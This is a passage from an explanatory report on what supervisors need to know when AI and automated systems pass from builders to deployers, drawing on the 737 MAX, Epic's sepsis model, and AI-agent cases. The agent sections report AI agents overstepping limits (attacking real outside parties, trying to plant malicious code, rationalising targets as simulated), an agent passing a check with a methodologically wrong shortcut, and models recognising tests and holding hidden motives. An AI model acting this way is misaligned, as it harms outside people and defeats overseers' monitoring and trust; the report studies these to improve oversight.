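An earlier Lion Air crew gives that argument some support. The day before the crash, they flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They had not heard of MCAS either, but they switched off the trim motor and completed the flight. They also had an extra pilot in the cockpit, who could think about the problem without flying the aircraft.

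The main weakness in Boeing's argument was that the fault came with other alerts. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019) that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to an unwanted MCAS movement but had not simulated the failed sensor that could cause it. A failed sensor also shook the captain's control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. The movement also looked unlike a textbook runaway, because it stopped when a pilot corrected it and resumed a few seconds later.

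Boeing could easily have described all this in writing. It told airlines about MCAS within two weeks of the Lion Air crash. The House report found that in March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve removing MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know how much more powerful MCAS had become.

Boeing also had a financial reason to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Minutes from a 2013 meeting show that employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could make certification and training more demanding.

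Indonesia's accident investigators, in their final report on Flight 610 (2019), listed nine contributing factors, including the missing information about MCAS. Others were the reliance on a single sensor, a replacement sensor that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly, and a sensor-disagreement alert that did not work on the aircraft. The handoff between two of the airline's own crews also failed. The previous crew left an incomplete account of their problems, so neither the engineers nor the next pilots knew how serious the fault was. The investigators also criticised how the accident crew communicated and divided the work.

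By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing and the FAA had warned airlines about the fault and directed pilots to the checklist. The Ethiopian crew switched off the trim motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's final report (2022) attributed the crash to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had a central role but objected that the report gave too little attention to the crew's performance, including their management of speed.

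The second crash is therefore evidence that a short notice would not have solved the problem. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 only after Boeing had changed both the design and the training. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back. Pilots must also train for the fault in a simulator.

### Epic's first sepsis model

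A nurse who received an alert from the first version of Epic's sepsis model knew that the patient's score had passed a threshold. The nurse could examine the patient and often had information that the model lacked. But the score gave little indication of how Epic had defined sepsis, which patients' data the model was trained on, or how often the model was wrong at that hospital.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had developed the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, using billing codes to help identify sepsis. The researchers defined sepsis differently, combining clinical criteria with diagnosis codes.

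The model scored 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. At the alert threshold Michigan used, the results were:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital stays with sepsis | 2,552 |
| Sepsis cases the model missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| All hospital stays that triggered an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Alerted stays in which the patient had sepsis | 12% |
| Sepsis cases the model flagged in which clinicians had not given timely antibiotics | 183 (7% of all sepsis cases) |

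Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The study measured the model's accuracy but not whether anyone came to harm because staff relied on it.

Epic disputed the findings. It said that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it, and that customers' administrators could see its formula and inputs. If so, much of the design knowledge was available inside each hospital, though perhaps not to the people answering alerts. Hospitals also can't tell from a list of inputs how well a model will work locally, and Epic's engineers could not have known Michigan's error rate until someone measured it there.

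One of the model's inputs shows how people can have information about a design without understanding what it implies. The health news site STAT reported in 2021 that the model used doctors' orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so the score could rise because staff had already made that judgment. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested for this at Michigan. The model scored 0.87 when they counted predictions from a patient's whole stay. It scored 0.62 when they counted only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, little better than chance, when they counted only those from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

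A clinician who knew this would have had good reason not to treat the score as an independent second opinion. Epic could have given that warning in one sentence, provided its engineers had recognised the effect.

Michigan's staff did notice a different problem without outside help. COVID-19 patients were setting off so many alerts that the hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020.

In 2022, according to STAT, Epic changed its sepsis model's definition of when the condition begins, made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. The second version was more accurate than the first, but hospitals still had to test it locally.

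Even the first version could be useful in the right setting. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 patients in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a health system in Ohio. In one group, the model's alerts went to doctors and pharmacists, who could help get antibiotics to the patient. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in that group and 3.0 hours with standard care. MetroHealth's staff had not designed the model either, so their result suggests that it matters who receives an alert and what they can do about it.

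### AI agents in a biology laboratory

An AI agent receives a goal, plans the steps and carries them out using other software. Its operators can usually inspect the finished work, but finding out how the agent did it takes longer. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes this problem in a computational biology laboratory. Scientists there were testing whether Claude Code, Codex and other agents built by outside companies could do ordinary research tasks properly.

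The team set tasks, ran the agents without watching them continuously, and then examined the results and the records of what the agents had done. One task used data from videos of fruit flies under a light that went on and off. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average those across the group.

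The agent's answer passed the automatic check because it fell within the allowed margin of error. When the researchers reviewed the procedure, they found that the agent had used one fly's data to represent the whole group. The lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong". It was within the margin because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

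The agents' builders probably could not have warned the laboratory about this shortcut, since they had not programmed it and may never have seen it. They could have given a general written warning that agents sometimes skip steps. The scientists caught the error because they knew how to analyse fly behaviour and could compare a record of the agent's work with that method, and knowing how the agent worked inside played little part.

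Reading every record would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. Passi and Singh cite a study in which the five cooperating agents of Magentic-One exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a 7,230-word log. Even if a deployer gave an operator complete access to such logs, the operator could still have no realistic chance of finding an error in time.

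The laboratory's experience comes from a project designed to find agents' mistakes. Scientists who use the same agents for their own work may check less carefully, particularly when the answer seems reasonable. We cannot tell from this case how often agents make such errors.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had much more experience with agents. In July 2026 it set several models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It gave them internet access and turned off some of the builders' safeguards to measure what the models could do. Some of the agents then acted against real people and organisations outside the test.

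AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

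The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. The team running the evaluation began looking at the agent's records within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. An outside maintainer of the software project, who had no part in the test, had refused the malicious code and did not need to understand Mythos 5 to do so.

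AISI's staff knew that the agents had internet access and that the safeguards were off, but they had not anticipated that an agent would use the access this way. Earlier models had made the risk seem acceptable, and AISI acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to the agent within the intended limits. These were faults in AISI's own test design, which its staff could have documented and checked without Anthropic's help.

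Anthropic's own record makes it doubtful that the company knew anything that would have changed the outcome. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests built by an evaluation partner. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts after the fact. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, and Anthropic did not notice it until August, even though it had full access to its models and their records. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

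The agents' written reasoning might not have alerted a supervisor either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI researchers replayed the incident in simulation with several models. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the agent attacked. Mythos 5 often justified its actions by wrongly concluding that the people were simulated. A monitor that accepts such an explanation may let the action through.

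Supervisors could not have relied on the model's answers to predict what it would do. Mythos 5 often answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person, yet attacked when the researchers let it continue the task under the same conditions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not establish this without detailed design information from the builder, which AISI lacked. That information would help explain the behaviour, although a supervisor could have stopped the agent without it.

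AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. By October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring of evaluations, and resumed most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also searched about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

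### Was missing knowledge really the cause?

Each of these failures has a plausible explanation other than operators' ignorance of the design. Patriot crews had little time and too little practice. The MAX pilots faced several alarms at once. Hospital staff received many false alerts, and AISI had not arranged for anyone to watch its agents live. If these conditions alone caused the failures, explaining the design to operators would have made little difference.

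Some people coped without design knowledge. The Lion Air crew on the day before the crash had never heard of MCAS, and MetroHealth's staff gave antibiotics sooner with help from a model they had not built. Others failed despite having relevant knowledge. The Vincennes crew had more control over their system's rules than Patriot crews did, and the Ethiopian pilots had at least some warning about MCAS. Anthropic was slow to find unauthorised actions by models it had built itself.

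Workload and missing knowledge can make each other worse. A single failed sensor can shake the control column, trigger false airspeed warnings and push the nose down, and a pilot who doesn't know this may see three separate problems instead of one. The Patriot tactical director had only seconds to act, which was when he most needed to know that making a launcher ready would fire it. More time or a better understanding of that effect might have saved the F-18.

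Incentives also help explain why operators lacked the knowledge. Boeing wanted to avoid expensive training, and leaving MCAS out of the manual helped it do so. A regulator that treats the commercial pressure and the omission as competing causes will overlook the connection between them. The Patriot crews lacked the knowledge more because the Army was confident in a system that seemed to have succeeded in 1991.

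The evidence that missing design knowledge mattered is strongest for the first MAX crash and the F-18 shootdown, where operators needed a specific fact about what the system would do. It is weaker for the sepsis model, because better information could have led staff to rely on the score less but would not have made its predictions more accurate. The agents' operators more urgently needed to see what the agents were doing and compare it with what they were supposed to do. They still needed someone who knew the task well enough to recognise a bad step.

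| Case | What the operators knew | What the builders knew that they did not | Could someone have written it down? | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Drills and firing procedures | Where the automatic mode came from and why it handled ambiguous tracks badly | Yes; the Army had early guidance and Hawley's 1992 paper | Short training, inexperienced crews, time pressure, identification failures |
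| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | How to fly the 737 and the runaway-stabiliser checklist; after the first crash, some information about MCAS | How MCAS worked, its reliance on one sensor and its increased power | Yes; Boeing removed it from the manual | The design itself, several alarms at once, maintenance errors, crew performance, pressure to limit training |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | The patient's condition, the score and the alert threshold | How Epic had defined sepsis and trained the model | Mostly; local accuracy needed a test at each hospital | Weak predictions, many false alerts, differences between hospitals |
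| AI agents, 2025–2026 | The laboratory knew its scientific method; AISI knew its test set-up | More about how they had trained the models, but probably not the specific actions in advance | General warnings, yes; each agent's actions needed a record and someone to review it | Long logs, checks on results alone, flawed test instructions, no purpose-built live monitoring at AISI |

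## Listing what a supervisor has to know

The Lion Air pilots had no description of MCAS, and the Patriot tactical director may not have known that readying a launcher would fire it. Someone could have explained either fact in a few sentences. A deployer can look for such gaps before a handoff by listing what a supervisor has to know to notice a fault and act on it, who knows it now, and whether that person can write it down.

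### Seven kinds of knowledge

The list should cover:

- the system's purpose and assumptions, including the cases its builders never meant it to handle
- what normal behaviour looks like, such as usual volumes, running times and seasonal changes
- past failures and near misses (faults that somebody caught before they did harm)
- which alarms are usually false, and how to recognise the exceptions
- what the system depends on, including data feeds, network links, other software and people
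- what each intervention will cause, and what it will leave undone
- whom to call, at what hours, and what that person has the authority to do

Each entry has to be specific enough to act on. For example, a note about an alarm that is usually false should describe what the false alarms have in common. A supervisor told only that the alarm is "usually false" may learn to ignore it, even when it is correct.

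Some entries on the list concern things outside the system. Tyler Capital's head of trading had to know about a network provider's transatlantic cables. Others concern the limits of a control, such as a kill switch, which does not undo completed trades. Reports of near misses need as much detail as reports of failures, and the earlier Lion Air crew's report did not give enough.

### Drawing up the list

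The steps below draw on the failures in the previous section. They are a suggestion, not an established standard.

1. Start with the supervisor's decisions, such as accepting an output, correcting it, changing a setting, stopping the system or restarting it. For each one, ask what the supervisor would need to know to decide well.
2. Ask the builders and the deployer's staff to fill in the seven kinds separately, then compare the answers. An item that only one side thought of is one that a joint meeting could easily have missed.
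3. Go through test results, incident reports, old alerts and support requests, because people forget faults that they fixed quickly.
4. Put a person's name beside each item. "The engineering team" may turn out to mean one engineer who is about to leave.
5. Mark each item as written, unwritten, impossible to put fully into words, or unknown to everyone. The unknown items tell a supervisor where to expect surprises.
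6. Give the draft to a future supervisor who did not help write it, and have that person work through past cases with nothing else to consult. Every question they have to ask becomes a new item.
7. Choose a way to check that a supervisor has each piece of knowledge, and decide who will revise the list when the model, its data or its use changes.

The list may be too long for anyone to memorise. A supervisor needs to remember whatever they will have no time to look up. The Patriot director had seconds, so he had to know from memory what his order would do. Tyler Capital's staff had time to telephone the exchange, so a good contact list could serve them almost as well as memory.

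### A compiler passed to a second team

Complete documentation does not guarantee that its readers will understand a system. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, which one group had written and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and a contract entitling it to the first group's advice.

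The second group sent its plans to the first for review. In several major cases, the second group had ignored facilities already built into the compiler and proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. The original programmers spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives. With their help, the second group produced the compiler it wanted. Other programmers later took over the compiler without that help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

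The documentation discussed the neglected facilities at length, but the second group did not see that this information applied to their problem. Naur thought that no document could fully solve this, because deciding whether a new problem resembles an old one takes a sense of similarity that nobody can reduce to rules.

His other case is closer to supervision. A producer sold a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. The producer's own fault-finding programmers had worked on the system full-time for years, since the design stage. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they already knew and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they regularly ran into difficulties because they had misunderstood the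 documentation. The producer's fault-finders resolved these difficulties easily.

Naur said the original programmers had a "theory" of the program, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the activity it supports, justify its design, and see how best to change the program. Naur wrote that a program dies when the team holding its theory breaks up, even though it may keep running and producing useful results. The death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently.

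He also held that a new team cannot recover the theory from documents alone. His evidence is too thin for a claim that strong, because it consists of cases he had seen or heard about from those involved, with no comparison group or count of successful handoffs. He was mostly concerned with changing programs, and a supervisor who only has to stop one needs to know less. But the factory system suggests that a deployer should not assume its staff can diagnose faults just because they have the manual.

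### A laser that nobody built from the papers

Sociologist Harry Collins found a similar problem among physicists. In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and other laboratories tried to build their own. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports interviews at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

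Several people he spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or hired someone who had worked at one. Even after a visit, an attempt often failed, and more visits and calls followed. But someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

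Some of the secrecy was deliberate. Scientists answered a visitor's questions without volunteering anything, and the visitor often did not know what to ask. One scientist told Collins that he had always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". A deployer's staff may face the same behaviour from a vendor that wants to protect its product.

But the laboratories with working lasers did not fully understand them either. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A laboratory that followed this advice could not overcome the difficulties. However, another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Builders can therefore unintentionally pass on requirements that don't matter and leave out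 ones that do.

Collins allowed that a laboratory working only from publications might reinvent the laser. He also noted a later article with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American laboratory had begun building from it, but its first step was to telephone the authors to check the measurements.

### Unwritten and unwritable knowledge

In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) later sorted the knowledge that passes through personal contact into five kinds. The table gives an invented example of how each might arise when a company hands over an AI system.

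| Collins's term | What it means | Example in an AI handoff | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The holder does not want to share it, or has no room to include it | A vendor leaves an embarrassing test failure out of the manual | Yes, if the vendor is willing or the contract requires it |
| Mismatched salience | The holder does not realise that the other person needs it, and the other person does not know to ask | Engineers never mention that each message should contain one document, because they can't imagine anyone sending two | Yes, once somebody raises it |
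| Ostensive | People grasp it by seeing, pointing or feeling | An engineer points to the part of a moving chart that looks wrong | Not in words or pictures alone |
| Unrecognised | The holder does something important without knowing that it matters | An engineer always restarts two programs in the same order | Only after someone discovers its importance |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how | An experienced clerk senses that a letter is not in the customer's own words | Not at present, and perhaps never |

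Concealed knowledge and mismatched salience involve things that builders could write down but haven't. A deployer can record much of this by asking builders which problems they left out of the manual, what they do that the instructions don't mention, and what surprised the last person to join the team. The other three kinds of knowledge need demonstration and shared work, which the next section covers.

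Collins developed these categories while studying measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. For about 20 years, a Moscow team had reported values as high as 400 million on the scale physicists use, while nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million. A group in Glasgow got above 100 million in June 1999, after exchanging visits with the Russians.

Some of what the Glasgow group had lacked was already in print. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000), an earlier version of the study, notes that a published diagram showed the crystal hanging from a very short thread. Readers could easily think the drawing was simplified, but the short thread was in fact the better arrangement. The group had also been inclined to accept a value after getting it repeatedly for a morning, whereas their visitor would keep making tiny adjustments for days. A manual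 can tell people to be patient, but the group had to watch him to learn how much patience the work took.

Some tacit knowledge stops mattering when engineers build it into equipment. Collins notes that "turnkey" methods, which package an experiment so that others can run it, can replace the skill. A deployer can similarly set an automatic cap on payments so that it relies less on a supervisor's sense that an amount looks too high. Anyone who changes the cap still has to know why it is there.

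### What builders know about a trained model

Naur assumed that a program's authors could justify each part of it. Nobody can do that for a trained model, because its behaviour comes from numbers that a computer adjusted during training. In their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The builders may have what Naur called a theory of the training process and of the ordinary software around the model, but not of the model itself.

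The builders still have three things that a deployer usually lacks: the training data, their test results, and a record of incidents. The training data can settle questions that watching the model cannot. For example, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found signs that the model strongly represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. A deployer could have noticed and reported the odd replies but could not have searched the training data for the cause.

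Test results also help, as long as the model behaves in use as it did in the test. It may not if it can recognise a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude suspected an evaluation on 26% of the problems in a widely used coding test, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. These figures depend on an imperfect method of reading the model's internal state, and suspicion does not necessarily change behaviour. Even so, a supervisor should know the conditions under which the builders tested the model as well as the score.

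A builder that hosts a model for many customers may see a fault that any one customer would rarely encounter. But the builder has to look for it, and Anthropic's first search of its own records missed one serious incident, which went unnoticed for months.

The company that sells an AI agent may have built it on a model that another company trained. In that case, the seller can explain its own instructions and software, but it has no more access to the training data than its customers do. The deployer should therefore find out which company has each piece of information a supervisor needs.

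### What interpretability tools add

Interpretability researchers try to find out how models work internally. With their tools, builders can learn some things about a model that its outputs do not reveal. Most of these tools require access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so a customer of a hosted model usually cannot use them.

The method behind the Russian example uses two more copies of the model. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. In the versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

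Anthropic tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motive. None of the auditors had the training data used to implant the motive. AI auditors using the descriptions failed in most attempts, but they identified the motive in 12% to 15% of them, compared with less than 3% for auditors using other tools.

The descriptions can also be wrong. They sometimes include details that are not in the text the model was reading, so the researchers look for recurring themes and seek other evidence before trusting them. The method takes too much computation to run on every word of a long record, which limits its use for live supervision.

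A tool can help predict a web agent's failures without fully explaining them. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model lists of the actions available on live websites. In 32.6% of its 2,071 actions, the model chose something not on the list, often a search box the page did not have. A simple statistical test of the model's activations could predict these errors before the model wrote anything, scoring 0.80 on the scale used earlier for the sepsis models. Adjusting the activations corrected 85% of the errors but spoiled 7% of the valid actions.

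Aghzal and colleagues could not trace the errors to a few parts of the model. Their best attempt at adjusting particular components fixed only 8.9% of the errors. The adjustment that worked better lost much of its effect after a minor change in how the prompt listed the actions. A deployer could make that change without thinking of it as changing the system. If a vendor supplies a warning tool of this kind, the supervisor's list should include the prompt format the tool depends on.

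For now, builders can use interpretability to fill in some unknown items, but not to write a complete account of how a model will behave. Methods are improving, and larger models may behave differently.

### What only the deployer knows

The deployer knows which cases the system receives, who will use the results, and what consequences a mistake would have in that setting. Builders can measure a model's error rate on their test cases without knowing any of this.

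The cost of a mistake affects how much checking makes sense. Suppose checking one decision costs *c*, an uncaught error costs *L*, and a check always catches the error. Checking is then worthwhile when the probability of an error is greater than *c*/*L*. If a check costs £10, that threshold is 5% when an error costs £200 and 0.5% when an error costs £2,000. Two deployers could therefore buy the same model with the same error rate and be right to supervise it differently.

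Deployers may find it hard to collect what their own staff know. In *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran used four years of fieldwork at a large fashion company to compare two projects in which the same in-house AI developers sought expertise from staff they had no authority over, such as store managers and supply-chain specialists. The developers succeeded in one project and failed in the other.

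The developers did better when it was clear whose job the task was, when the task was central to that job, and when everyone did it in much the same way. These findings come from two projects at one company, but they suggest that a deployer should first ask the people who do the task every day, and consult several of them if they work differently. Narayanan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which experts withheld knowledge because they feared a system would replace them. Staff may speak more freely if the deployer has already told them what will happen to their jobs.

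Some of the deployer's knowledge may not belong to any one employee. Collins argued in a 2010 book, which Taber (2013) reviewed, that an important part of tacit knowledge is collective, held by a society more than by the individuals who draw on it. An office's sense of what counts as a reasonable excuse for a late form may be an example. A supervisor from outside would probably have to spend time with the group to learn it.

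### How developers oversee software agents

Software developers were among the first people to supervise AI agents as part of their daily work. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents to write software. They published the study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, in June 2026. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

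These developers understood software well but had not built the agents. One had asked another team to set up an agent and could only guess who had chosen the model behind it. Others were unsure how the agents reasoned or what happened to the data they sent.

They did much of their supervising before an agent started work, by restricting what it could do, agreeing a plan with it and breaking large tasks into small ones. They reviewed the results once the agent had finished. They rarely watched it work, partly because small tasks finished quickly.

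Some people who worked with AI agents had learned from experience things that a supervisor has to know. One had learned about an agent's normal behaviour, noticing that it tended to start doing things nobody had asked for after 30 minutes to an hour. Another had learned what happens after an intervention. Correcting an agent halfway through rarely got it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

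Reviewing everything an agent produced took too long for most of them, although one developer did read and approve every line. Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four rules of thumb that developers used to save time:

- If the agent's plan is good, assume that it followed the plan.
- If the code passes its tests, assume that the code is correct.
- Skim the results, summaries and explanations for signs of trouble.
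- When the subject is unfamiliar, trust the agent.

Each of the first three can work if the supervisor knows something more. Relying on the plan requires knowing how often the agent departs from it. Relying on tests requires knowing what they leave out, as the biology laboratory in the previous section found when an answer passed the automatic check despite a faulty method. Skimming works best for someone who has seen enough normal results to recognise an odd one. These are also reasons developers can lose their understanding of AI-written code, a problem covered in a later section.

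Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the riskiest rule after a handoff, because almost everything is unfamiliar to a new supervisor. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing their answers can catch an error that only one agent makes, but it helps little if both have learned the same mistake.

The researchers did not measure how many faults the rules caught or missed. Most participants worked at well-resourced companies, and they gave their agents relatively small tasks. The study is therefore better evidence of how skilled people cope when they cannot check everything than of how well their methods would work on longer tasks.

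### An invented example: an agent that sorts insurance claims

Suppose a home insurer buys an AI agent to sort incoming claims. The agent reads the claim form, photographs and policy record, then sends the claim for immediate payment, ordinary handling by a person, or a fraud investigation. The vendor built the agent on a language model that another company trained and hosts. The supervisor will be an experienced claims handler who has never written software.

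The insurer, the vendor and all the details below are invented.

| What the supervisor has to know | Who holds it | Can someone write it down? | How to check that the supervisor has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is for household damage and must not receive injury claims | Vendor and the insurer's claims managers | Yes | Show the supervisor ten claims and ask which should never reach the agent |
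| The vendor tested it on claims that customers wrote themselves, so brokers' summaries may confuse it | Vendor | Yes | Describe a new agreement with a broker and ask what could go wrong |
| On most weekdays 50% to 60% of claims go to immediate payment, but fewer do after a storm | Vendor for test figures; insurer for live figures | The figures, yes; a feel for an odd day, only partly | Show charts from 20 past days and ask which three had faults |
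| In tests, the agent sometimes accepted an old photograph as proof of new damage | Vendor | Yes, if the vendor will disclose it | Include such a claim in a practice batch |
| During the trial, a clerk noticed just in time that the agent was about to pay 40 claims twice | The clerk | Yes, but nobody has | Ask how the supervisor would spot the same fault if the clerk were on leave |
| The duplicate-claim alarm is usually false when neighbours report the same burst pipe | Experienced claims handlers | Mostly | Have the supervisor sort a mixture of true and false past alarms |
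| If the nightly policy update fails, the agent uses the previous day's records | Insurer's IT staff | Yes | Show several rejected claims from new customers and ask for the likely cause |
| Pausing the agent leaves new claims in a queue that no person sees, and does not recall payments | Vendor and the insurer's IT staff | Yes | Have the supervisor pause a test copy and account for every claim |
| Some delays do much more harm than others, such as one that leaves a family without heating in January | Claims handlers | Only partly | Ask the supervisor to rank ten wrongly sorted claims by urgency, and compare the ranking with those of other experienced handlers |
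| One person at the vendor can read the agent's logs on a Sunday, and one at the insurer can stop payments | Both companies | Yes | Have the supervisor reach both people on a Sunday |

Most of this could be written down, but not by the vendor alone. Knowledge of the near miss with the double payments is especially easy to lose, because only one clerk knows about it, no customer complained, and the vendor may never have heard of it.

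The list also needs to include faults that nobody can explain. The vendor knows that the agent sometimes accepts old photographs but doesn't know why, and the company that trained the model may not know either. So the supervisor should not assume that the fault will always look as it did in the tests. The agent might also accept an old repair bill, for example.

If the company hosting the model replaces it with a newer version, the usual payment rate, the problem with photographs and the pattern of false alarms could all change at once. The insurer's staff might notice only that the agent seemed different. The contract should require the vendor to tell the insurer before such a change, so that the insurer can retest those three entries and correct the list.

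## Handing the system over and keeping the builders reachable

New supervisors can learn some of what they need to know only through demonstration and shared work, so they need time with the builders on the running system as well as a list of what to know. The deployer also needs a way to reach the builders later, because some faults will not appear until the builders have moved on to other projects.

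### The handoff, step by step

The six steps below are a suggestion. The evidence for them comes mostly from ordinary software, and the examples use the invented insurance agent from the previous section.

The builders first hand over documents, including runbooks, which are written instructions for responding to a known kind of fault. A runbook for a failure of the agent's nightly policy update, for example, should explain how to confirm the failure, pause the agent, pass the waiting claims to people and contact the insurer's IT staff. Someone who did not write the runbook should test it, because writers leave out steps that seem obvious to them.

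Next, the new supervisors watch the builders at work. The builders say aloud what they are looking at and why they are ignoring a particular alarm. The supervisors will learn little about faults in a quiet fortnight, so they should also replay old incidents.

Then they swap places, with the new supervisors making the decisions while the builders watch and step in only to prevent harm. A builder may notice gaps in a supervisor's knowledge that the supervisor isn't aware of, such as when the supervisor looks at the wrong chart. Each time a builder has to give a hint, somebody should add it to the runbook.

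A trial period follows, in which the new supervisors run the system and the builders stay on call. It should last long enough to include some unusual days, such as those after a storm. One named person has to be in charge at any moment, because if two teams can both stop the agent, each may wait for the other to do it.

The trial ends when the supervisors meet criteria that both sides wrote down before it began. The insurer might require that, without help, every supervisor can diagnose eight of ten past faults and the weekend shift can pause and restart the agent. A fixed end date is a poor substitute because it can arrive before the builders have taught the supervisors anything.

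Finally, the deployer keeps the right to hand the system back if it turns out to be less reliable than the builders promised, or changes too much for the supervisors to keep up. The agreement has to state who would take the system back, how quickly, and at whose expense. Otherwise, the vendor may have reassigned the whole team by the time the deployer tries to use this right.

### How Google takes over a service

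At Google, specialist teams of software engineers called site reliability engineers (SREs) keep important services running. In *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*, a chapter of a 2016 book, Google described how these teams take over a service from its developers. Most of the steps above have a counterpart in that process.

The SREs can refuse. Developers ask for their support, and the requests exceed what the teams can handle. A team takes on a service only if it is important enough, both sides agree on staffing, and the service passes a production readiness review. The review has several phases:

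1. One to three SREs meet the developers and agree on a reliability target, a training schedule and any disruptive design changes that the service will need.
2. The reviewers study the design and recent incidents, using a checklist written for that service. One item asks whether an update reaches too much of the system at once, and another whether the service reports all its errors.
3. Both teams fix the weaknesses in order of importance. The length of this phase varies most.
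4. The reviewers train the rest of their team, usually with the developers' help. Training can include talks on the design, a close look at how requests travel through the system, and practical exercises.
5. The SREs take over responsibilities and access rights gradually, while the developers remain available to advise them and act as backup.

Each takeover typically occupied two or three SREs for two or three quarters of a year, and services had to queue for a review.

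The third phase is easy to leave out when a company buys a system, but it can save a lot of training. If an alarm is usually false, the builders can fix it before the handoff so that nobody has to learn when to ignore it. A customer has the most influence over such repairs before it accepts and pays for the product.

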